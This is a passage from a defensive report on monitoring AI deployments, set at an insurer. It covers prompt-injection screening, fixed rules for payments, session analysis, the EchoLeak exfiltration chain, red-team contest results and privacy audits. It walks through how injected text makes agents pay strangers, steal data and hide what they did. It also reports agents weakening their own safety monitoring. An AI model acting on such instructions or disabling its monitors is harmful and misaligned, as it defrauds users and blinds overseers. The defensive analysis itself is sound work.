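The number of successful attacks still grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker needs about 140 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A program that sends emails automatically can easily make that many, though it would be a lot for a person with one insurance policy. An organisation that lets an agent read outside text should expect some attacks to get past the model and plan to detect them elsewhere in the workload.

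### Screening requests and answers

Suppose a claimant sends the insurer a garage invoice that includes, in text too faint for staff to notice, an instruction to pay a stranger's bank account. The insurer can examine the invoice before the assistant reads it, and can then examine the assistant's answer, the payment it requests, and the session as a whole.

Request screening comes first and can stop an attack before it has any effect. Some checks are simple, such as looking for faint text or limiting how many documents one person can send in an hour. Limits on volume also help against resource exhaustion. Other checks use a classifier, a model that estimates whether a text contains an attack. Screening has to cover everything the assistant retrieves, including web pages and old emails, as well as what users type.

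Its weakness is that the classifier judges the text without knowing what the assistant will do with it. An attacker can phrase an instruction as ordinary business correspondence, and attacks may have no typical style for the classifier to learn. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their contest into 27 strategies. The most successful one worked in only 4.3% of cases, not far above the average, so a filter that recognised only that strategy would have missed most of the successful attacks.

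If the invoice gets through, the insurer can still screen the assistant's answer before anyone reads it. An output screen can check for bank details, other customers' names, links to unfamiliar websites, or an answer much longer than usual. But the payment may have gone out before the assistant writes its summary, which may not mention it.

In the second contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those attacks also met the criteria for concealment. More robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took harmful actions in only 1% to 3% of attempts, but 24% to 46% of those attacks still hid what had happened. A screen that examined only the final answers would have found little in these cases. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether a monitor could detect them from the model's written reasoning or internal activity, and they note that suppliers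 usually do not show customers the full reasoning.

### Fixed rules for tool calls

A tool call is the structured request that an assistant sends to other software, such as a payment system. It has only a few fields, so ordinary code can check it against fixed rules before anything happens. The insurer might permit a payment only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The amount is above zero and no more than $500.
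- The payee's account is the one on the claimant's policy.
- The insurer has not already paid an invoice with that number.
- A member of staff opened the claim in the same session.

The hidden instruction names a stranger's account, so the payment system rejects the payment however persuasive the instruction was.

Security specialists increasingly favour such rules. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business AWS advise that instructions in a prompt are only suggestions, and recommend refusing every action that a rule does not expressly allow. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that a layer of fixed rules was also among the most frequent requests in submissions to NIST on agent security.

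Engineers can test these rules far more thoroughly than they can test a classifier. The rule on amounts always gives the same result for the same number, and a computer could quickly check all 50,000 permitted amounts, from one cent to $500. A tester can also try $500.01, a negative amount, a missing amount and an amount in euros. A classifier has to deal with any text, so its test score applies only to inputs similar to those in the test sample.

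Fixed rules still miss attacks that stay within them. If the hidden instruction is only to approve a false $400 invoice and pay the claimant's own account, the payment meets all four conditions. The rules limit the loss on each invoice but cannot show whether the garage repaired the car.

### Analysing whole sessions

Twenty false invoices for $400 each fall within the payment limit, although together they total $8,000. Session analysis looks for such patterns by examining requests, documents, tool calls and answers together in sequence. It can reveal slow model extraction, repeated attempts at evasion, or a series of permitted actions that adds up to something nobody requested.

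An attacker may also spread an attack over several sessions or agents. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) presents a method for linking such attacks and tests it on incomplete logs. Randomly deleting records of tool calls gradually weakened the method. On traces from existing agent software, removing the prompt text weakened it more, partly because the method used the attacker's writing style as one of its clues. The paper recommends preserving the order of tool calls and, where privacy rules allow, at least a summary of each session.

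Session analysis often comes too late to prevent the first loss. Attackers may also be able to influence the records it uses. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which attackers used requests to plant misleading entries in a system's operating records. AI agents managing the system read those entries and compromised their own computers. A filter that checked the structure of the records blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. Any organisation that uses a language model to read its logs should treat the logs as untrusted text.

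### EchoLeak and the missing records

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past several of these layers in one attack. Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May and published it in June under the number CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, use public information to reconstruct how the defences failed:

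1. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's classifier missed them because the email read like a normal request to a person.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email and obey it by placing confidential data in a web address within its answer. The output filter removed ordinary links but did not recognise a less common format.
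3. The employee's software loaded the address automatically as an image, so nobody had to click on anything. A fixed rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch content from other sites, and so it passed the data on.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, which left the employee with no reason to be suspicious.

The fixed rule worked as written, but its list of approved sites was too broad. A test that tried only unapproved sites would have found nothing wrong. Engineers therefore need to test whether data can get out by any route, as well as whether each rule works as specified.

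Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which attackers could use prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use. That claim is debatable. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, although those typically required the victim to click on a link.

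Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Outsiders cannot judge how reassuring that is, because they cannot check what Microsoft's logs would have recorded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the evidence an investigator would need: the email Copilot read, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

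Conventional security products do not fill this gap. According to VentureBeat, neither EchoLeak nor a separate Copilot failure in early 2026 triggered alerts in web firewalls or the software that protects employees' computers. Anyone looking for past misuse had to rely on Microsoft's audit logs, which were also incomplete. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a flaw that let people access sensitive data through Copilot without being recorded in the audit log. After researchers found another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, in 2026, the security firm Echelon Cyber advised organisations to search the records on employees' computers as well.

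A useful record of a tool call contains more than the time and the tool's name. The example in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the session, the user, the versions of the model and agent software, the step of the plan that led to the call, and the permission the agent used. With such records, the insurer could list every payment the assistant made under one permission after its plan changed. Reddy and Gujral also advise keeping the sources the assistant read and its outgoing traffic. Even then, investigators may not find where an attack entered. According to *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), session logs describe the agent's actions but omit the function in the underlying program through which malicious text enters.

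Full records are expensive and create a new store of private data. *Clawed and Dangerous* and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* both propose storing hashes in place of the full text. An investigator who still has a suspicious email can use its hash to confirm that the assistant read it, but nobody can search hashes for an instruction they have never seen. The insurer could keep the full text for a short time under strict access limits, and the hashes for longer.

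### Why most alarms are false

Even complete records are of little use if staff have no time to investigate the alarms. Suppose that a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless requests:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

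If an analyst needs five minutes to review each alarm, one day's alarms take 84 hours, which is more than ten analysts can cover in a working day. Analysts who see about 111 false alarms for every real one will probably start to dismiss alarms without looking at them.

In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, about 99% of the detector's alarms would be real. In daily use, harmless requests outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to 1, so for half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 11,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 33,000 harmless requests without a single flag to show that the detector had that low a false-alarm rate.

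A second detector that examines only the flagged requests can greatly reduce false alarms. If it also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but they may well misclassify the same requests, especially if they were trained on similar examples. If the second detector flags 20% of the harmless requests that reach it, 200 false alarms remain. Giving it different evidence, such as the tool calls that followed the request, can make shared mistakes less likely.

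The insurer could also run the detector on fewer requests. Willison argues that data theft becomes a danger when a system combines private data, text from possible attackers and a way to send data out. A similar principle applies to payments. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 100,000 requests involve both outside text and a payment or outgoing message, and that 8 of the 10 attacks are among them. The original detector would raise about 20 false alarms if applied only to those requests.

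| Arrangement | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector for all requests | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two detectors with unrelated mistakes | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Two detectors with related mistakes | 8.1 | 200 | 4% |
| One detector for high-risk requests only | 7.2 | 20 | 27% |

Despite their improvements, the arrangements in the lower rows all catch fewer attacks than the single detector. A narrow scope is worthwhile if the attacks outside it can do little damage, which the insurer should check whenever it gives the assistant a new tool.

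How many false alarms are tolerable also depends on the response to each alarm. Twenty a day are a small nuisance if a claims handler only has to approve each payment by hand, but they would harm many honest people if each alarm automatically locked a customer's account.

### Recurring red teaming

The detector's 90% catch rate applies only to attacks like those in its test. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, the NIST centre that also ran the monitoring workshops, calls for security evaluations that keep changing as attackers do. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which new attacks easily defeated defences with no previously reported failures.

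Gray Swan now repeats its indirect injection contest, with one round in late 2025 and five more between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An ordinary company does not need a public contest, but its red team can likewise combine old attacks with new ones.

The insurer can check whether earlier repairs still work by storing every successful attack and replaying them all after each change to the model, instructions or tools. Each attack needs several runs, because many that succeeded in the second contest failed when Dziemian and colleagues retried them on the same model.

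The choice of old attacks also matters, because a collection from weak models can make a strong one look safer than it is. The 44 attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had defeated Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Some attacks need little adaptation. One template, with small wording changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When researchers publish an attack on another company's assistant, the insurer should try it on its own assistant.

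Developing new attacks takes people with time to experiment. Changing one element at a time helps them see why an attack worked. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) used this approach to study 14 models.

The results of different rounds can be hard to compare. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the second contest, so a lower success rate in a later round might only mean that the best attackers stayed away. The insurer should record who took part, how long they worked and how many attempts they needed for the first success. An increase from two hours to two weeks in the time the same team needs to succeed is better evidence of progress than a fall in the percentage of successful attempts.

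### Testing the monitor with planted cases

When a monitor raises no alarms, it may have stopped working or there may be nothing to report. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) therefore includes validating and securing the monitors themselves. The most direct way to validate a monitor is to plant cases that should raise an alarm and check whether they do.

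At the insurer, a tester could submit invoices with hidden instructions, using an invented customer's name and a bank account that belongs to the insurer. One manager knows which cases are planted, but the analysts do not. For each case, the tester notes which layer detected it, how long the alarm took, what the analyst did, and whether the log is complete. Like other test cases, these should stay out of the training data.

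Datadog Security Labs used a similar method on the logs of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building assistants. Its researchers performed administrative actions that should appear in the audit log according to Microsoft's documentation. When they searched the log 24 hours later, some of the actions were missing. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it in September 2025, and a new test in October found all four reported events. Later, two of the four again failed to appear consistently. Log checks therefore need a schedule too, because a single successful test after the repair would have given false confidence.

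Planted cases also let the insurer estimate how many attacks the monitor misses, which it cannot do from real alarms alone. If the monitor catches 27 of 30 planted cases in a month, or 90%, and analysts confirm 270 real attacks in the same month, the best estimate of the true total is 270 ÷ 0.9 = 300, so the monitor missed about 30. But with only 30 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 73% to 98%, so the monitor could have missed anywhere from 6 to almost 100 attacks. The number may be even higher, because testers can plant only the kinds of attack they have thought of.

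A simpler test can run every hour. A program sends one harmless request that must trigger an alarm, and calls the duty engineer if no alarm arrives. This detects a broken connection or a full disk within the hour, but does not show whether the monitoring would detect a clever attack.

The monitor needs protection from the agent as well as from outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The insurer should not give its assistant permission to change the monitor's rules, settings or logs, and should run the hourly test from a computer the assistant cannot reach.

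## Monitoring for leaks of private data

A service can leak private data without any attack. If the insurer's assistant summarises the wrong customer's medical letter for a claims handler, a detector built to catch attackers will find nothing. In the public draft of *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1*, Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson (2025) warn that managing cybersecurity risk is not enough to manage privacy risk. They define privacy events as problems that people could experience because an organisation handles their data, from embarrassment to discrimination or financial loss.

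The final version of NIST's Privacy Framework 1.1, dated December 2026, includes a new part on AI. NIST advises teams to assign responsibility for privacy, review their policies as the system changes, and decide how much personal data the model needs (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details*). The framework is voluntary, and *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1* (Data Governance Signal) reports that NIST is still developing the implementation guidance. For now, organisations have to design most of their own checks.

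Private data can leave the insurer's workload by four main routes:

| Route | Example at the insurer | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Documents fetched for the wrong user | A motor claims handler receives a summary of a travel customer's medical letter | Access tests with synthetic users |
| Inferences about a person | A summary names an illness that no document mentions | Inference tests on invented letters |
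| Memorised training data | A model repeats a policy number from a past claim | Planted marker records |
| Monitoring logs | A contractor reads medical letters in an error log | Log audits |

*MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a longer list, a draft from the industry consortium MLCommons that sorts the risks into five domains and grades incidents along a six-stage chain. MLCommons plans to base benchmarks on the draft in 2027.

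### Access tests with synthetic users

An assistant that searches documents usually works from an index, a copy of the text arranged for fast searching. Permissions on the original files do not protect this copy unless the search software checks them too. The insurer can test this with invented people:

1. Create two customers, A and B, and a claims handler who may see only A's files.
2. Put a different random phrase in each of B's documents.
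3. Sign in as the handler and ask questions that only B's documents can answer.
4. Search the answer, the fetched documents and the tool calls for B's phrases.
5. Sign in as someone who may see B's files and ask the same questions. The phrases should now appear. If they don't, the search is broken and the clean result in step 4 means nothing.

Step 4 has to include the fetched documents because the assistant may read B's letter without mentioning it. The answer then shows no leak, but the assistant could reveal the letter's contents when it answers the next question.

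A permission check is ordinary code, so any leak is unacceptable, and an engineer can usually find the cause of each failure. The tests can also cover every combination. With 12 staff roles, there are 132 ways for one role to see another's files, and a computer can try them all overnight. Some tests should involve a change, since a copy can remain after the permission that justified it has ended. The tester can move the invented handler to another team, or delete one of B's letters, and then ask again.

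### Inference tests

Access tests cannot catch harmful inferences, such as the cancer diagnosis the assistant deduced from pharmacy receipts. Pogorelec reports that NIST's example of this kind of harm is the smart electricity meter, whose readings can reveal patterns of activity inside a home.

To test for inferences, the insurer could write 100 pairs of invented letters. The letters in each pair are identical except that one mentions a medicine that suggests a particular illness, and neither names the illness. If the assistant's summaries name the illness for 30 of the letters that mention the medicine and 1 of the letters that don't, the assistant is inferring the illness from the medicine. Without the letters that omit the medicine, the insurer could not rule out that the assistant often mentions common illnesses anyway.

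Someone then has to decide which inferences are acceptable. A handler checking whether the policy covers a medicine may need to know what it treats, but a handler paying for a lost suitcase does not. The tests reveal only the inferences the team thought to look for. A team that tests for illness may miss pregnancy, debt or religion, so it should add new subjects regularly.

### Marker records

A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them later. In *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, Lausson (2026) recalls that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it reproduce data.

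A marker record, or canary, is an invented record that the operator plants in the training data to test whether the model memorises it. Suppose the insurer trains its own language model on old claims. It writes 1,000 invented claims, each with a random eight-digit reference number, and flips a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. After training, a tester gives the model the beginning of each claim and asks for the rest. The chance of guessing a given number is one in 100 million, so even one correct completion is very strong evidence of memorisation. The claims left out of the training data serve as a comparison.

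Real customers may appear in the data many times, so the insurer should plant some markers once and others ten times. It can also put markers in the documents that its rented assistant reads, and test each new version the supplier releases. If a new version completes a marker, the supplier has probably trained on the insurer's data, though it may have done so even if no version completes one.

Operators can use existing software for some of these tests. On 7 December 2026, four French public bodies, including the data protection authority CNIL, released PANAME, a free library for testing whether a model leaks personal data. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* reports that about 30 companies tried it before release and that it works with or without access to a model's internals. The four bodies stress that a test that finds no leaks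 does not prove there are none.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

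P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If δ is negligible, the ratio is at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 at ε = 0.5. A result that has a 10% chance without a customer's data would then have at most about a 16.5% chance with it. A smaller ε gives more protection, but if ε and δ were both zero, the result could not depend on the data at all and the model would learn nothing.

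Delta (δ) is an allowance for results that break the ratio. For a dataset of a million customers, δ should be much less than one in a million, because a program that picked one customer at random and published that person's whole file would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million.

The usual way to train such a model is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which repeats four steps:

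1. Pick a random sample of the training records.
2. Calculate how each record would change the model's weights.
3. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no record has a large influence.
4. Add up the changes, add random noise to hide each record's remaining influence, and update the weights.

This method protects the records used in training, but not the letters that the assistant reads at work. It also does not prevent inferences from general knowledge. A model learns from many people's data which medicines treat cancer, so removing one person's data would barely change what it can infer about her.

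A supplier's differential privacy guarantee can also be weaker than it seems. If ε is 0.5 per claim and a customer has made ten claims, the guarantee for that customer as a person is only ε = 5. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published as NIST Special Publication 800-226, helps organisations judge such guarantees. It arranges the factors to consider in a pyramid and lists "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in implementing the mathematics in software. A buyer should at least ask for ε and δ, whether they apply to a record or a person, and how many releases they cover.

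### How privacy loss adds up

Each new model trained on the same data reveals a little more about the people in it. The simplest rule, basic composition, adds up the values of ε. If the insurer retrains its fraud model every month for a year on the same claims, at ε = 0.5 each time, the total is:

12 × 0.5 = 6

The values of δ add up in the same way. A total ε of 6 is a weak guarantee because e^6 is about 403, so a result with a 0.1% chance without a customer's data could have a 40% chance with it.

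The sum applies when a person's data went into all twelve models and an attacker can study all twelve. If each month's model used only that month's claims, a customer who claimed once would have a total of 0.5.

Basic composition is also pessimistic, since its total allows for every retraining revealing as much as possible about the same person, which is extremely unlikely when each run adds fresh noise. Tighter accounting uses related definitions, such as Rényi and concentrated differential privacy, which describe the privacy loss in more detail. The operator adds up the losses under one of these definitions, then converts the total to ε.

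Suppose each retraining has the same privacy loss as adding normally distributed noise once, with ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million. By the exact formula for such noise, which Steinke and colleagues quote, the twelve runs together have an ε of about 1.9 at the same δ. This is a tighter bound than the earlier one for the same models. In this case the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, which is about 3.5 for twelve runs.

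If the insurer had set a yearly limit of 2, basic composition would allow only four retrainings, while the tighter method would allow all twelve. The extra retrainings are useful because prediction models tend to get worse without them. The insurer should keep a running total that includes any other models or statistics it releases from the same claims, and check it before each retraining.

### Membership inference as an audit

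A proof of differential privacy applies to the procedure on paper, which the software may not follow. For instance, a programmer might forget to shrink the large changes in step 3, and the model would still train normally. An audit looks for such faults by attacking the model.

The usual attack is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership can itself be private. If an insurer trains a model only on the records of customers it has investigated for fraud, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour was investigated.

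The auditor tests records that were in the data and records that were not. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the first group that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the second group that it flags. The definition of differential privacy applies to any result, including "the attack flags this record", so:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

When δ is negligible, this becomes:

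ε ≥ ln(TPR ÷ FPR)

A true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 1% implies that ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3, which would contradict a supplier's promise of 0.5.

These rates are estimates, so the auditor needs a confidence interval for each. A cautious calculation divides the lower end of the interval for the TPR by the upper end of the interval for the FPR. With 95% intervals and independent results, the same two rates support very different conclusions:

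| Records tested in each group | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | ε is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 (no evidence of a leak) |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.0 |

The auditor must also choose the attack's cut-off before seeing these results, because trying many cut-offs and reporting the best one will overstate the leak.

An audit can only set a lower limit on ε, and an upper limit requires a mathematical proof. An attack that guesses at random has equal true and false positive rates, so their ratio is 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the attack shows only that ε is at least 0, which is true of any model. The model could store whole records word for word and a poor attack could still fail to detect it. An audit report should therefore name the attack and the number of records tested, because "no leak found" means little without them.

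### Auditing in one training run

Measuring the two rates directly from the definition can take hundreds of training runs. Steinke and colleagues showed how to do it with one, by using many marker records at once:

1. Choose a set of markers and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give each marker a score for how strongly the model seems to remember it.
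4. Guess that the markers with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest were not. Make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is negligible, differential privacy limits the chance that each guess is correct to e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1), which is about 62% at ε = 0.5. With 100 guesses, 71 or more would be correct less than 5% of the time, so an auditor who gets 80 right can reject the claim that ε is 0.5. Steinke and colleagues proved that these guesses are valid evidence even though they all concern the same model.

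In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier whose privacy loss, ε, was proven to be at most 4. The audit showed that ε was at least 1.8, so the true value could be anywhere between the two. The auditor saw the model's weights throughout training, which an outsider normally could not. The markers used for the audit reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

An organisation that rents a finished model cannot randomly choose which records go into the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method for this case that compares records known to be in the training data with records known not to be. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as the age of the records, so the method has to correct for those differences.

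### How well the attacks work on language models

The strongest membership attacks compare the model under test with many "reference models", some trained on the record in question and some not. Training so many language models is very expensive, so most earlier researchers used weaker attacks or small models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They used 128 reference models for each attack in the main experiments.

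They measured the attacks' success by the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Against models trained once on each text, the usual practice for large models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Repetition made the attacks more successful. For one model trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. An insurer that trains its own model on a few years of claims may well repeat the data, so the lower figures may understate its risk.

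The attacks revealed membership much better than they revealed text. Hayes and colleagues checked the 1,000 records that the attack most confidently identified as members of one model's training data and found that 713 were members. They then tried to make the model complete those records. For the easiest record to extract, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An operator therefore has to test separately for membership and extraction, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

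Their work also shows that poorly chosen comparison records can make an attack look more effective than it is. Earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many used texts written after the model's training as the non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising recent writing. Flipping a coin to decide whether each marker goes into the training data avoids this problem.

All of these models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. The study is still good evidence that the failure of an attack that uses little compute is little guide to whether a model leaks private data, because weaker attacks have often performed no better than guessing. The insurer's fraud model is probably small enough to retrain many times, which makes a strong audit practical.

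### Logs and the people who read them

Sampled summaries, answers sent to an AI judge and saved sessions all hold copies of private data. A log audit checks where those copies go:

1. Submit an invented letter containing a unique phrase.
2. The next day, search for the phrase in every log, error report, backup and supplier console that the insurer can reach, and compare the places where it turns up with the approved list.
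3. Compare the people who opened each log with the people allowed to, and ask a sample of them why they did.
4. When the retention period ends, search again to confirm that the phrase has gone.

The harder decision is what to keep in the first place. The insurer might choose these rules:

| Record | Kept for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily counts of requests, errors and alarms | Several years | Everyone who runs the service |
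| Times, versions, tool calls and document hashes | One year | Security analysts |
| Full text of sessions that raised an alarm | Until the investigation closes | Named investigators |
| Full text of all other sessions | 30 days | Nobody without a manager's approval |

Limits on keeping and reading logged text have drawbacks. Microsoft published the EchoLeak flaw five months after researchers reported it, so a customer who kept text for only 30 days could not have searched older emails for signs of an attack. But keeping text longer exposes more of it if someone breaks into the log. If the assistant reads 1,000 letters a day, keeping them for a year would expose 365,000 letters instead of 30,000. Limits on reading can also delay repairs. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its diagnosis of faults in its Claude models.

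Removing names offers limited protection, since a letter about a rare disease in a small town may still identify the patient. Totals are safer but less detailed. One simple method makes a count differentially private at ε = 0.5 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8, if each person can change the count by at most one. A rise in complaints from 3,000 to 3,300 would still be obvious, but a rise from 3 to 6 could be hidden by the noise. Publishing the count daily would also use up the privacy budget quickly.

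Another method is to suppress small groups, though readers can sometimes work out the missing values. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report omits the "high" category, readers can tell that the one remaining conversation belongs to it.

### Anthropic's Clio

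Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, is a large-scale attempt to learn from conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
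3. A model describes each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues separately checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private data in the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also found abuse that no single conversation would have revealed, such as a network of accounts producing spam for search engines.

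The protections limit what Clio can detect. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it loses detail, cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and is unsuitable for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and allows a small number of authorised staff to trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic still needed access to individual cases, but aggregation allowed it to limit that access to a few people.

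Clio also has no formal guarantee, because differential privacy is hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. The evidence for its privacy comes from tests, whose results depend on the kind of attacker the testers assume. In 2026, Anthropic gave a privacy team at Imperial College London the results of three studies by outside researchers. Anthropic reports that the team, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, could not re-identify anyone. The team did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group.

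*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) considers an attacker who can also plant conversations in the data. The experiments used a local copy of Clio, run on artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, sex and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, and was almost always right when confident. The success rate fell as the total number of chats grew. The model that checks the descriptions failed to detect major leaks.

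Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes the dates of a study only afterwards and planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attacker might need millions of conversations, but they point out that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance.

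The two results are compatible, since the Imperial team examined finished descriptions and planted nothing. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a service with enormous traffic, but it would not apply to the insurer if it summarised a few thousand claims a month in the same way, because a claimant could easily submit enough documents to influence a group. The insurer's auditors should therefore plant documents as well as read the finished summaries.

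## Monitoring whether outputs stay valid and reliable

A workload can be secure and leak no data but still give wrong answers. The insurer's fraud model is easier to check than its document assistant because it produces one number per claim, and investigators eventually determine whether some of those claims were fraudulent. The document assistant writes free text, may answer the same request differently each time, and depends on a model that its supplier can replace.

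### Three ways for a fraud score to go wrong

In *data drift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, if an advertising campaign brings in many young drivers, whose claims the fraud model has always scored poorly, the model's overall error rate rises, even though it would give any particular claim the same score as before.

The *mix of outcomes* changes when fraud becomes rarer or more common but honest and fraudulent claims each look the same as before. Suppose the model flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, about 75% of the flagged claims are honest. If fraud falls to 1%, that share rises to about 86%, even though the model separates the two groups as well as before. The insurer can raise the cut-off score instead of retraining the model.

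*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For example, fraudsters might start attaching real garage invoices to false claims, so claims the model has learned to classify as legitimate are now often fraudulent. The insurer then usually has to retrain the model on recent claims or give it new information.

### The population stability index

A common measure of data drift is the population stability index (PSI). The operator divides the inputs into bins, records the share of cases in each bin at the baseline (expected) and now (actual), and calculates:

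PSI = sum over all bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

The index is zero if the shares have not moved, and every change in either direction increases it. By custom, many operators investigate when it reaches 0.1. Suppose that the insurer sorts claims by size:

| Bin | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 5% |
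| Medium claims | 30% | 30% | 0 | 10% |
| Large claims | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 30% |

The index is about 0.06, too low to trigger an alarm. But the overall error rate has risen by over a fifth, from 11.5% to 14%, because more claims now fall in the bin where the model is least accurate.

The alarm can also sound when the error rate has fallen. If the shares had moved to 70%, 20% and 10%, the index would be about 0.18, enough to trigger the alarm, although the error rate would have fallen to 8.5%. This can happen because the index measures how far the mix has moved without measuring how well the model handles each bin.

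Small samples also inflate the index. With ten bins and a large baseline, the index averages about 0.1 for a week of only 90 claims, even if nothing has changed. The insurer should therefore calculate how large the index can get by chance at its own claim volume, and set the threshold above that.

Concept drift can leave the index at exactly zero. Suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but the new trick with invoices raises the error rate on small claims from 5% to 15%. The overall error rate rises from 11.5% to 16.5%, but the index stays at zero because it is calculated without the correct answers. Calculating it on the model's scores doesn't help, since an unchanged model gives the same scores to the same inputs.

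### What a drift alarm says about harm

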